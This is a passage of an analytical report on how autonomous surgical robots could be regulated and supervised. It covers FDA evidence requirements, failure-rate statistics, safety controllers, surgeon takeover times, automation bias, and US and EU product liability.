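The case for the present approach is that risk depends on the procedure as well as the robot. The FDA can ask for a large trial of a robot that sews bowel and much less for one that moves a camera, without first agreeing on a definition of autonomy. It can also change its mind, as it did with ROBODOC. The main drawback is unpredictability. A manufacturer has to develop a product far enough to ask the FDA a useful question, and a small company can run out of money before it gets an answer. That answer may not help the next manufacturer.

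Lee and colleagues propose clearer rules based on levels of autonomy. An expanded version of their LASR scale would define what a manufacturer must show for a more advanced robot to count as substantially equivalent. This would address predicate creep, because manufacturers could not treat a move to a higher level as a minor change. They also discuss putting robots at levels 4 and 5 in class III, which would ensure rigorous evaluation but could slow development. They accept that levels do not measure risk, so their rules would also have to account for the procedure.

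For robots at the highest levels of autonomy, Yang and colleagues suggest that the FDA certify that the design is safe and that the medical profession license the robot much as it licenses human surgeons. This would address the problem that the FDA does not regulate medical practice. They do not explain what examination a robot would have to pass, or whether a software update would require a new licence.

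A third approach sorts technologies by risk. Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, set it out in a white paper for SAGES, a US society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons. Their argument starts from the fact that surgery is often irreversible. A doctor may have time to check a doubtful diagnosis, but a surgeon who follows bad guidance and cuts the bile duct cannot undo it. They propose three tiers:

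| Tier | What it covers | Route | Main evidence before sale | Reports after sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Planning and analysis with no direct guidance during surgery | Streamlined 510(k) | Usability and basic safety tests | Yearly |
| **Moderate** | Real-time help while the surgeon keeps control | 510(k) or De Novo | Clinical studies at several sites, human factors tests | Quarterly |
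| **High** | Systems that can start an irreversible action independently | De Novo or PMA | Extensive clinical trials, analysis of failures | Monthly, with a compulsory registry |

The definition of the high tier is useful because reviewers could check whether a robot can cut or sew before anyone approves the action, without deciding whether the robot is at level 3 or level 4. By this test, the suturing robot that waits for approval of each stitch would fall in the moderate tier, and the learned policy would fall in the high tier.

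However, Guzman and colleagues do not apply the test consistently. They put "semi-autonomous" systems in both the moderate and the high tier. They also put MIRA and Versius in the high tier, although surgeons control both robots from a console, apparently because both were new devices without a clear predicate, which the high tier also covers. A manufacturer could therefore face the strictest requirements because its robot is new, even if the robot does not act independently. The white paper also leaves blanks for the number of procedures in a high-risk trial and the deadline for reporting a critical incident.

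## What must be proved when the robot chooses the action

If a surgeon approves every action, the manufacturer has to show that the robot carries it out accurately. If the robot chooses the action, the manufacturer also has to show that it chooses well given the range of anatomy, bleeding and unexpected events it will encounter in patients. This is much harder to show, partly because serious mistakes in surgery are rare.

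### Accuracy and judgement

When a surgeon has approved a cut along a certain line, that line defines the correct result, so an engineer can have the robot make the cut in plastic bone or a cadaver and measure how many millimetres it strayed. Because each cut gives a measurement, a modest set of cuts shows both the typical error and how much it varies.

There is no fixed reference for judging a choice made during surgery. Whether to clip a tube now, clear away more tissue first or stop and call for help depends on the patient, and good surgeons may disagree. Nobody can list every situation in advance and recreate it in a bench test. The worst errors either happen or don't, so each operation shows only whether a disaster occurred, and nearly always none did.

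Scoring a robot's choices requires deciding which errors matter most. Guzman and colleagues compare two imaginary melanoma detectors. One catches 90% of melanomas and correctly clears 90% of harmless spots, while the other catches 96% but clears only 30%. They prefer the second because a missed melanoma can kill, but for a less dangerous condition they would favour fewer false alarms. A surgical robot that stops at the slightest doubt will seldom cut the wrong tube, but it may stop too often for surgeons to find it useful.

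Tests in simulators suggest that a system's position accuracy carries over to a physical robot more reliably than its success rate does. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* found seven studies that tested a system in both settings. Average position errors differed by at most 0.61 mm between the two, but success rates differed by up to 50 percentage points. The studies covered different tasks, so this is only weak evidence.

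Bench tests of accuracy can also be misleading. The STAR suturing robot placed stitches less reliably in live pigs than on artificial bowel. So a robot that waits for a surgeon's approval still needs tests on living tissue, but its manufacturer knows what to measure in those tests.

### How many operations it takes

Suppose a robot completes *n* independent operations without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

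*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The upper bound on the failure rate is about 31% for the eight pig gallbladders on which SRT-H succeeded, and 63% for the three rabbits in which a learned policy had control. Counting tasks instead of gallbladders doesn't lower the bound for a whole gallbladder. SRT-H performed 17 tasks on each one, or 136 in all, which puts the failure rate per task below 2.2% if the tasks are independent. But the robot has to get all 17 tasks right in a row, so the bound for a whole gallbladder is still 31%.

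Surgeons do far better than this bound. A serious risk of gallbladder removal is injury to the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a review of keyhole gallbladder surgery, reports major injuries in 0.1% of planned operations and 0.3% of emergency ones. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reports injuries in 0.23% of conventional keyhole operations and 0.72% of robotic-assisted ones. The table applies the formula to these rates.

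| Benchmark | Injury rate | Injury-free operations needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Major injury, planned keyhole surgery | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| Any injury, conventional keyhole surgery | 0.23% | about 1,300 |
| Major injury, emergency keyhole surgery | 0.3% | about 1,000 |
| Any injury, robotic-assisted surgery | 0.72% | about 415 |

A manufacturer that could choose its own benchmark could thus cut the requirement by a factor of seven. Published rates vary even more widely, from 0.09% to more than 3% in the studies listed in *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy*. The lowest figure comes from 572,223 British patients and counts only injuries that needed reconstruction, while the highest comes from 183 New Zealand patients who had already had stones cleared from the duct. In an analysis cited in *Validation of the new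 "Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification" system*, rates also fell from 0.69% in the late 1990s to 0.22% in 2010–2014.

Completing 1,000 operations without an injury is also a demanding test. A robot with a true injury rate of 0.3%, the same as the benchmark, would have only a 5% chance of passing. Even a robot with a true rate of 0.1% would have a 63% chance of injuring at least one patient. After one injury, the manufacturer would need about 1,580 operations in total to show a rate below 0.3%.

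The formula assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the patients the robot will treat. Suppose that one patient in ten has unusual anatomy, about the share of pig organs that the SRT-H team excluded, and that a manufacturer tests its robot on 1,000 ordinary patients and none is injured. By the formula, the injury rate for ordinary patients is below 0.3%, but the test doesn't measure the rate for the others. If the robot injures 5% of the others, the overall rate could be as high as 0.77%.

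In a comparison of conventional and robotic-assisted surgery, high-risk patients had about twice the injury rate of low-risk patients, whichever method was used. Tests on similar, carefully prepared organs therefore leave out many of the cases where injuries are most likely.

A separate problem is that operations may not be independent evidence, since a thousand operations by one team with one model of camera share any weakness in that setup. Marano and colleagues point out that each observation of a surgeon at work belongs to a particular operation, team, machine and hospital, and that a safety claim about any of these levels needs repeated, properly sampled observations at that level.

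Some decisions need less proof. A robot that moves the camera badly spoils the view, but the surgeon can move it back. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, software that produces new text, images or other content. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper grades risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output would do. The Chamber, a business federation, wants the FDA to base its evidence expectations on these two measures. A robot that cuts tissue on its own initiative would rank near the top on both.

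### Limiting the task

The manufacturer has less to prove if the robot's job is narrow. If a surgeon exposes the tubes first, the robot only has to clip and cut them, not find them. The manufacturer could also exclude emergencies and patients with known unusual anatomy, which would leave fewer situations to sample.

But surgeons also do better with easier patients. In low-risk patients, conventional keyhole surgery injured the bile duct in only 0.15% of operations. Restricting a robot to such patients would make its cases less varied, but the robot would need about 2,000 injury-free operations to show a lower rate, compared with 1,300 for patients in general.

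An operation that begins within the robot's limits can also move outside them, for example when an artery starts to bleed. If the robot has to recognise this, the manufacturer must prove that it does so reliably, which is again a matter of judgement. The software in the rabbit experiment could not reliably recognise even the phase of the operation. If the surgeon has to notice instead, safety depends on the surgeon's attention.

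### A separate safety controller

Another approach is to let a learned policy propose each movement and have a separate, simpler program check it. The checking program can use a control barrier function, a formula that gives the robot's distance from danger as a single number, *b*. The number is positive where the instrument is safe and zero at the edge of a forbidden zone. The controller permits only movements that satisfy

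d*b*/d*t* ≥ −γ*b*

Here d*b*/d*t* is how fast the safety margin is changing, and γ is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The closer the instrument is to the zone, the more slowly it may approach. If *b* is the distance in millimetres and γ is 5 per second, the instrument may approach at up to 50 mm per second when it is 10 mm from the zone, and at up to 10 mm per second when it is 2 mm away. At the edge, it may not move any closer.

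In *SSP*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026) built such a controller for surgical policies. At each step, it calculates the movement that meets the condition and is closest to the one the policy outputs. The calculation uses a learned model of how the robot moves, so the controller adds an allowance for the model's errors. A second barrier keeps the robot near positions from the training demonstrations, where the model is most reliable.

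The team tested the controller in simulation on four tasks, such as picking up a needle, with a forbidden sphere or cylinder in the workspace. Without the controller, a policy trained by trial and error and aided by demonstrations entered the forbidden zone in 50% to 98% of runs, depending on the task and the shape. With the controller, it never did. The team then tested the needle and gauze tasks on a research version of the da Vinci. In ten trials, the policy always entered the zone without the controller and never did with it. Ten trials without an entry are, on their own, only enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 26%.

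The controller worked less well with other policies. A policy trained purely by imitation still entered the zone in up to 18% of simulated runs. In the needle-picking task, it picked up and delivered the needle without entering the zone only 12% of the time, although it succeeded 99% of the time when collisions did not count. Besides avoiding collisions, the robot must be able to finish the task without getting stuck.

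Hu and colleagues prove that a robot that starts in a safe position will stay safe. The proof assumes that the model's errors stay within the allowance, which they base on the largest errors they measured. The collisions suggest that this assumption, or another one, did not always hold. Raising γ from 5 to 25 roughly halved the average safety margin in one test, and Hu and colleagues warn that a high value may leave the controller too little room to correct for delays.

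A safety controller helps with regulation because it turns part of the judgement problem into an accuracy problem: an engineer can test on a bench whether an instrument stays out of a marked zone. But someone must first mark the zone in the right place. In these experiments, the team set the zones in advance as fixed geometric shapes, whereas a bile duct moves and may lie hidden under fat. A surgeon or robot that mistakes the bile duct for the smaller tube leading to the gallbladder would put the barrier around the wrong tube. The team hopes to detect the zones from camera images, but the manufacturer would then have to prove that this detection works.

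*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* reports that fewer than 3% of the applied studies it reviewed used explicit safety constraints, formal verification or evaluation aligned with regulation.

### Testing in stages

A manufacturer can also build up the evidence gradually, so that few patients face a robot about which little is known. Guzman and colleagues recommend the IDEAL framework for surgical innovations, whose name stands for idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term monitoring. For robots that use AI, they cite advice to proceed as follows:

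- **Stage 0:** Engineers test the AI components separately and then in simulation.
- **Stages 1 and 2a:** Surgeons use the robot on its first patients and report the results under a guideline for early trials of AI.
- **Stage 2b:** Several hospitals follow groups of patients and agree on which patients and measurements a trial should include.
- **Stage 3:** Researchers compare the robot with a suitable alternative in a randomised trial.
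- **Stage 4:** Hospitals monitor results in routine use.

Simulation is most useful for events too rare or dangerous to arrange in patients. *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (Wachs, 2026) describes simulators as a safe way to train autonomous systems on rare events, but notes that they are often only as good as the data behind them. If a simulator's artificial blood flows or hides tissue differently from real blood, applying the failure-rate formula to a thousand simulated haemorrhages bounds the failure rate in the simulator, not in patients.

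The early clinical stages have a different weakness, which is that they measure the safety of the robot and surgeon together, because the surgeon will stop the robot before it does harm. Counting the surgeon's interventions is still useful because they are much more common than injuries, so differences between versions of the robot show up sooner. But some interventions will have been unnecessary, and nobody can be sure which.

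Even a randomised trial is unlikely to show whether a robot changes the rate of rare injuries. Researchers would need about 16,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the injury rate from 0.3% to 0.15%. THINK Surgical's trial for its knee robot had 115 patients. The first good estimate of a rare injury rate would therefore come from stage 4, when many hospitals are already using the robot.

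The FDA is still deciding what evidence to ask for. It issued draft guidance for surgical robots in September 2026 and planned a two-day workshop on evaluating systems with autonomous or remote capabilities (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). Industry and patient groups want the guidance to address questions about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, in *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. The agency has made guidance on AI and surgical robots a priority for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

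### When patients, equipment or software change

A learned policy can get worse even when no part of the robot has worn out, because the policy's performance depends on how closely the robot's surroundings resemble the training data. Guzman and colleagues call this performance drift and list new patient populations and changes in clinical workflow among its causes. A hospital might buy a camera that shows colours differently, or start sending the robot patients whose gallbladders are more inflamed. Guzman and colleagues write that current rules give too little direction on how to detect drift and respond to it.

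Counting injuries would reveal drift far too slowly. A hospital that removes 200 gallbladders a year at an injury rate of 0.3% expects 0.6 injuries a year. If the rate doubled, it would expect 1.2, an increase it could not distinguish from chance. Hospitals would have to pool their data or monitor more frequent events, such as missed grasps and interventions by the surgeon. Guzman and colleagues recommend automatic error logs, a standard way of classifying incidents, and set procedures for when performance falls below a threshold.

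The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the software on newer data. However, retraining produces a different policy, so a thousand injury-free operations with the old version do not prove that the new one is safe.

### Predetermined change control plans

Normally, a manufacturer needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how this works for devices with AI, and the agency issued the current version of the guidance in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

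- a description of each change;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, with pass marks set in advance;
- an assessment of its benefits and risks.

The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol exactly. In one of the guidance's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to use a different reference standard in the tests. The company therefore needs a new submission.

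Every change must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also limits how far a series of changes can move a device away from the version the agency first reviewed. When a later device uses this one as its predicate, the manufacturer must compare the later device with this device as it was before any changes under the plan.

In June 2025, the FDA cleared such a plan for Maestro, a surgical robot that moves the camera. Under the plan, its maker, Moon Surgical, may retrain the software to recognise more brands of instrument and may add cautery hooks, which cut tissue with heat. The new version must pass the same kinds of tests as the old one, and a Moon employee installs it.

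Maestro's plan works because engineers can test instrument recognition on stored video. A person marks where the instrument is in each frame, and engineers check whether the software finds it there. Stored video is much less useful for testing a policy that moves tissue. If the new version pulls harder or cuts elsewhere, the recording cannot show what the tissue would have done next. The manufacturer would need simulations, animal organs or live operations to test each update.

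The six examples in the guidance cover software that raises alarms, analyses images or recommends settings, but none covers software that operates on a patient. The table below applies the guidance's principles to a hypothetical policy that clips and cuts tubes during planned gallbladder surgery.

| Change | Could a plan cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a new camera | Probably | The guidance accepts new cameras that meet specifications set in advance |
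| Retraining on more demonstrations of the same task | Possibly | The intended use stays the same, but the tests must be able to detect worse choices |
| Better performance in a subgroup already covered | Possibly | The guidance allows this if the manufacturer specifies the data and tests |
| Use in emergencies | Very unlikely | The change extends the device to patients outside its original indications |
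| Dissecting tissue as well as clipping | Very unlikely | The robot would perform a new task with new risks |
| Removing the surgeon's approval step | Very unlikely | The robot would take over a decision that the original review left to the surgeon |
| Learning continuously from each operation | Uncertain | The FDA will consider automatic updates, but suggests setting boundaries on them |

Retraining is the hardest of these changes to judge because a plan needs a pass mark, and the most meaningful one, the injury rate, would take about a thousand operations to check after each update. A manufacturer would have to use a quicker measure, which could be misleading about safety. Closer imitation of the surgeon did not make the rabbit software safer, so a more dangerous version could have passed under a plan that measured only imitation.

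The guidance also covers whether the manufacturer has criteria for returning to an earlier version if an update goes wrong. Going back would protect later patients but could not undo a cut the faulty version had already made.

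## The supervising surgeon as safeguard and as responsible party

The regulator relies on the surgeon who supervises a robot both to catch its errors and to answer for the outcome. The surgeon's ability to catch errors lets the FDA accept a machine that sometimes makes them. The surgeon also answers to the patient, the hospital, the licensing board and, if necessary, a court. Lee and colleagues argue that clearances at levels 2 and 3 of their LASR scale depend on a surgeon who makes the final decision and carries the responsibility. However, a surgeon may have to answer for an injury that no surgeon could have prevented.

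### Half a second at 50 millimetres per second

To stop a robot from cutting the wrong tissue, a supervisor has to notice that something looks odd, understand that it is dangerous, decide to intervene, and press a button or take the controls, all while the instrument keeps moving.

The software controlling the robot in the rabbit experiment limited the instruments to 50 mm per second, according to Yee and colleagues. At that speed an instrument travels 25 mm in half a second, and surgical margins are often much smaller. For example, the experimental robot that removes tumours from model kidneys is meant to leave 6 mm of healthy tissue, which an instrument moving at 50 mm per second would cross in 0.12 seconds.

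| Time from first sign of trouble to standstill | Distance travelled at 50 mm per second | Highest speed that keeps within a 6 mm margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 25 mm | 12 mm per second |
| 1 second | 50 mm | 6 mm per second |
| 2 seconds | 100 mm | 3 mm per second |

Half a second is optimistic. In a Leipzig laboratory, medical students and newly qualified doctors took 0.63 seconds on average to press a pedal after hearing a tone when they had nothing else to do, and about 1.1 seconds while milling an artificial skull. They were waiting for the tone and did not have to interpret it, whereas a robot's wrong movement may at first look like a right one.

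The machine adds its own delay. Yee and colleagues measured how their robot arm responded to commands and found a pure delay of 0.085 seconds, followed by a gradual response with a time constant of 0.205 seconds. If the arm responded to a stop command in the same way, it would travel another 14.5 mm after the surgeon pressed the button, though an emergency brake might well be quicker.

These are worst cases, because a robot seldom moves at full speed next to an organ and a surgeon can often see where an instrument is heading. But the surgeon must then keep predicting the robot's next movement, which *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes as a large burden. A supervisor can probably catch a bad plan or a slow drift towards an artery, but not a sudden, fast movement.

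### How quickly people take over

Very little of the evidence on takeover times comes from surgery. In 2022, Nagy and Haidegger found that researchers who automate surgical tasks rarely test the handover from robot to surgeon, even though they consider emergency handover one of the most serious concerns. *Situation Awareness at Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (2020) describes an experiment in which seven people at a da Vinci console took over a simulated car. The console suited the experiment because users have to put their heads into the viewer, so the researchers could tell when someone was watching.

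More data come from driving research. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that 26 people in a simulator, travelling at 70 mph, took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when the car asked them to. Nothing dangerous was happening, so some may not have hurried. In another simulator experiment, the automation failed without warning two seconds before a hazard, and few drivers coped safely.

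A surgeon at a console is already looking at the right place and may react faster than a driver. But the spread of reaction times matters more than the average, because a safeguard also has to work when the surgeon is slow.

Experience does not necessarily make people intervene earlier. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) compared novice, intermediate and experienced supervisors of a robot navigating a map. The novices intervened earliest, usually at an obvious sign such as the robot stalling. Supervisors who knew the robot gave it more time to recover. That is sensible when a robot is stuck near a wall and waiting only wastes time, but if an experienced surgeon gave a cutting robot the same latitude, the patient could lose tissue.

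Takeover times also leave out the errors that nobody notices. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous error in 3% of operations. If supervisors stop 90% of these errors in time, 0.3% of patients are harmed, which is about the rate of major bile duct injury in emergency keyhole surgery. If they stop only half, 1.5% are harmed. We don't know what share surgeons would catch when watching a learned policy. The rabbit experiment could not measure this, because the policy made no dangerous error in its minute or so of control.

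Marano and colleagues suggest recording handover times and the delays in detecting and recovering from errors. A manufacturer could do this before sale by planting errors in simulated operations and counting how many ordinary surgeons stop in time. This would fit naturally into the human factors testing that the FDA may already require.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

Agler writes that automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily, is well documented across healthcare AI. Agler also warns that people who handle a device less may lose track of what is happening to the patient. The console can add to this loss of awareness. Marano and colleagues point out that it gives the surgeon a richer view of the operating site but can weaken cues from the rest of the room.

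According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, operators whose trust leads them to rely too heavily on automation may also respond more slowly because they are less prepared, although the evidence is mixed.

*Automation in Surgery* reports a survey of 213 surgeons at 94 German hospitals about image-guided navigation, which shows an instrument's position on the patient's scan. The surgeons said they trusted the systems, relied on them a good deal, and thought navigation improved their awareness of the situation. About a fifth showed signs of relying on it too much. All the surgeons surveyed used navigation regularly, so they may have been inclined to think well of it.

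The Leipzig skull experiment tested a more automated form of navigation, a drill that stops by itself near structures the surgeon must not damage. Each of the 14 participants operated once with the automatic stop and once without it. Three of them injured a protected structure without it, and none did with it. However, participants correctly answered an average of 1.0 of three questions about the skull's anatomy when they had the automatic stop, compared with 1.64 when they did not. They judged the drill's distance from each structure equally well in both cases, so the loss of awareness was limited, though it would matter most if the automatic stop failed.

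The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They looked at 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres and counted only examinations done without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

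The study was not randomised, so different patients or the time of year could explain part of the drop. Three months is also too short to show whether the doctors' skill would recover or decline further. The result is still relevant to surgery because the doctors seem to have become worse at noticing things on a screen, which is also a supervisor's main task.

*Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, however, reports that randomised trials and meta-analyses consistently show higher detection rates for colonoscopy with AI, especially for very small polyps, though nobody yet knows whether this prevents deaths. The software can therefore improve a doctor's performance while it is in use, even if the doctor does worse when it is unavailable.

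Practising with automation does not always harm learning. In a second Leipzig experiment, 21 students practised the skull operation five times, about half of them with the self-stopping drill. When all of them then operated without it, nobody injured a protected structure, and the researchers found no significant effect of the drill on learning.

A robot that sews or cuts would deprive surgeons of practice with their hands as well as their eyes. Nagy and Haidegger warn that lost skill could endanger patients when the robot fails and the surgeon has to take over, especially if failures are rare. Hospitals could have surgeons do some operations by hand to stay in practice, but if the robot were safer, the patients in those operations would face more risk.

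### Designs that give the supervisor time

Supervision works better when the robot waits for the operator to check each action. In STAR's live operations, up to a third of the stitches might have gone in the wrong place if the operator had not checked each one. STAR placed about 21 stitches per pig in about an hour, so the operator had to make a decision roughly every three minutes.

That arrangement would be impossible with the policy in the rabbit experiment. It carried out five steps a second and made a new plan after every three steps. At one plan every 0.6 seconds, or about 57 in the longest run, no surgeon could review them all. The surgeon instead chose when each phase of the operation began, but did not approve the movements within it. Approval is a real check only if the robot's plans are few enough and clear enough for a person to judge. It could also fail as a check if the robot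 asked so often that surgeons began to confirm each step out of habit.

Slowing the robot near blood vessels also gives the supervising surgeon time to intervene. If an instrument moves at 3 mm per second, a surgeon who needs two seconds to stop it can do so within a 6 mm margin. The safety controllers discussed earlier can impose this speed limit if the software has the vessel's location.

The robot can also estimate its own uncertainty and hand over control when the estimate is high, so that the surgeon need not watch every second. *Early Failure Detection* tests this on a research version of the da Vinci that manipulates soft tissue. Most earlier work used simulated tasks and simulated supervisors, but in this study real people intervened. The method's weakness is that the robot will not hand over control if it makes an error while its estimated uncertainty is low.

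A robot that interrupts the surgeon too often creates a different problem. The self-stopping drill in Leipzig often halted for technical reasons, such as when the tracking camera lost sight of the drill, and the participants had to look up each time to find out why. They rated their frustration at 15.0 out of 20 with the system and 6.4 without it, and the operation took 100 minutes instead of 64.

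### Meaningful human control

These conditions for useful supervision are also conditions for holding the supervisor responsible. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 argued that a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, does not really control the weapon. Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues applied the idea to surgery in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (2019). They do not count a surgeon's approval as meaningful control if the surgeon lacks the time or information to judge what is being approved.

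How much a surgeon has to do to stay in control depends on more than the level of autonomy. Ficuciello and colleagues place both ROBODOC and STAR at level 2 on Yang's scale for carrying out their tasks. But STAR works on bowel, which moves, unlike the bone ROBODOC works on, so its supervisor has to check more often and judge whether the robot is adapting properly. If a robot proposes strategies, the surgeon needs to understand the reasons for them and compare their merits. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that robots may need software that explains their proposals.

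They also identify a conflict in microsurgery, where surgeons join vessels and nerves at the limit of human dexterity. Automation is attractive partly because it could let less experienced surgeons offer these operations. But perhaps only the most experienced microsurgeons could spot a mistake by the robot, or finish the join by hand after one.

### Malpractice and product liability in the United States

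An injured patient in the United States can sue the surgeon for malpractice, the manufacturer for a defective product, or both. State law governs most of these claims.

In a malpractice case, the patient must show that the surgeon failed to do what a reasonably careful surgeon in the same field would have done (the standard of care), and that this failure caused the injury. A bad outcome alone is not enough. A surgeon supervising a robot might fall below that standard by choosing an unsuitable patient, approving a poor plan or ignoring an alarm. The hospital may share liability if it employs the surgeon or allowed someone without proper training to use the robot.

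A product liability claim usually alleges one of three faults:

- a manufacturing defect, where one robot differs from the intended design;
- a design defect, where the whole model is unreasonably dangerous;
- a failure to warn about a risk.

In many states, a patient who claims a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. That would be difficult with a learned policy, because one bad cut does not show that the training was faulty, and the patient would need experts to examine software and data that the manufacturer holds.

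Manufacturers normally warn the doctor, whom the law expects to pass on what the patient needs to know. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Supreme Court of Washington State held that the maker of the da Vinci robot also had a duty to warn the hospital that bought it. The patient had been injured in the first robotic prostate surgery his surgeon performed without an experienced colleague overseeing it.

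When a surgeon supervises the robot, the manufacturer can argue in its defence that a competent surgeon would have stopped it, and the surgeon can reply that nobody could have done so in time. Without measurements of how quickly surgeons detect and stop a robot's errors, a court must rely mostly on expert opinion.

### How the FDA route affects lawsuits

A 1976 federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court has interpreted this differently for devices with 510(k) clearance and devices with premarket approval (PMA).

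In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed Lora Lohr to pursue state-law claims against Medtronic after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. Medtronic had brought the pacemaker to market through the FDA's 510(k) process. The Court reasoned that the 510(k) process is a check of whether a device is equivalent to an older one, and that the FDA had not required this pacemaker to have any particular design.

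*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on the label. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval (PMA). The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that a PMA imposes federal requirements specific to the device, because the manufacturer has to make it almost exactly as the FDA approved it. Those requirements barred state-law claims that would have required something safer. A patient can still sue if the manufacturer broke the federal requirements, for example by selling a device that differs from the approved one.

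Most surgical robots on the market are 510(k) devices, and their makers can generally be sued under state law. The Supreme Court has not decided whether this is also true for De Novo devices, whose makers could argue that the special controls are federal requirements that bar such claims.

Nagy and Haidegger write that liability gradually shifts from the surgeon to the manufacturer as autonomy increases. In the United States, the choice of regulatory route could prevent that shift. Suppose a robot with a learned policy gets a PMA and then puts a needle through an artery faster than any surgeon could react. The patient may have nobody to sue, because a malpractice claim fails if the surgeon was not careless, and *Riegel* bars most claims against the manufacturer if the robot matches its approved design.

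The Court argued for shielding manufacturers from lawsuits on the grounds that the FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks for all patients, while a jury sees only the patient who was hurt. That argument is weaker for autonomous surgery, because clinical trials before approval will usually be too small to measure rare injuries, and lawsuits are one way those injuries come to light afterwards.

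### The new European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply from 9 December 2026. It covers products placed on the market after that date, so the 1985 rules continue to govern older ones. Under both, a manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if it was not careless. The new directive changes several things that matter for robots with learned policies:

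- **Software counts as a product**, whether it comes inside a robot or separately. The 1985 directive left this unclear. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt.
- **Liability continues after sale** while the manufacturer controls the software. A manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply one that was needed for safety.
- **Learning after sale counts.** Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective.
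- **Evidence is easier to get.** A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has made a plausible case. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Proof can be easier too.** If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a patient who shows that a defect or its causal link to the injury is likely can benefit from a presumption. The directive's preamble mentions innovative medical devices and machine learning as examples of complexity.

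The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. It cannot pay the patient less because someone else's mistake contributed to the injury, although it may be able to recover part of the money from that person. If a defective robot cuts an artery and the surgeon is slow to stop it, the patient can claim the full amount from the manufacturer. The 1985 directive had a similar rule, but the rule matters more for a product whose safety depends on a supervisor.

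National law, rather than the directive, governs when a surgeon is negligent. The directive is also separate from the duty of human oversight in the EU's AI Act. European law has no equivalent of *Riegel*, so a certificate from a notified body does not bar a patient's claim.

### Blame for errors nobody could catch

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This person protects the system and its maker in the way a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. A surgeon watching a robot that moves at 50 mm per second could easily become one. The surgeon's presence would help the manufacturer get clearance and, after an accident, defend itself.

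Ficuciello and colleagues would hold the surgeon responsible only for failing to exercise control properly, and only if more careful control might have prevented the harm. Malpractice law similarly requires the patient to prove that the surgeon's carelessness caused the injury. In principle, a surgeon should not lose a case over an error that nobody could have stopped, but a mistake that was invisible at the time can look obvious on a slowed-down recording. A detailed log would help, like the one in the rabbit experiment, which showed whether the policy or a person was controlling the instruments at each moment.

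There is also a case for holding the surgeon responsible for decisions that do leave time to think. The surgeon chooses whether the patient is suitable, where to place the instruments and when to hand over control. In two of the rabbits, the surgeon handed over control even though some position readings were outside the range of the demonstrations. If the policy had then cut the wrong tissue, it would have been fairer to question that decision than the surgeon's reaction time. Holding the surgeon responsible in this way only works if everyone knows who may start, stop and rescue the operation. Marano and colleagues consider even a technically capable function unsafe if it is unclear who may override it or recover from a failure.

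All the participants interviewed for *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* expected the surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot performed the surgical actions. They wanted someone who could adapt to changes and intervene. A surgeon who is present but has no time to intervene does not meet that expectation, and the patient may not know this. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that information for patients could include the surgeon's powers to override the robot.

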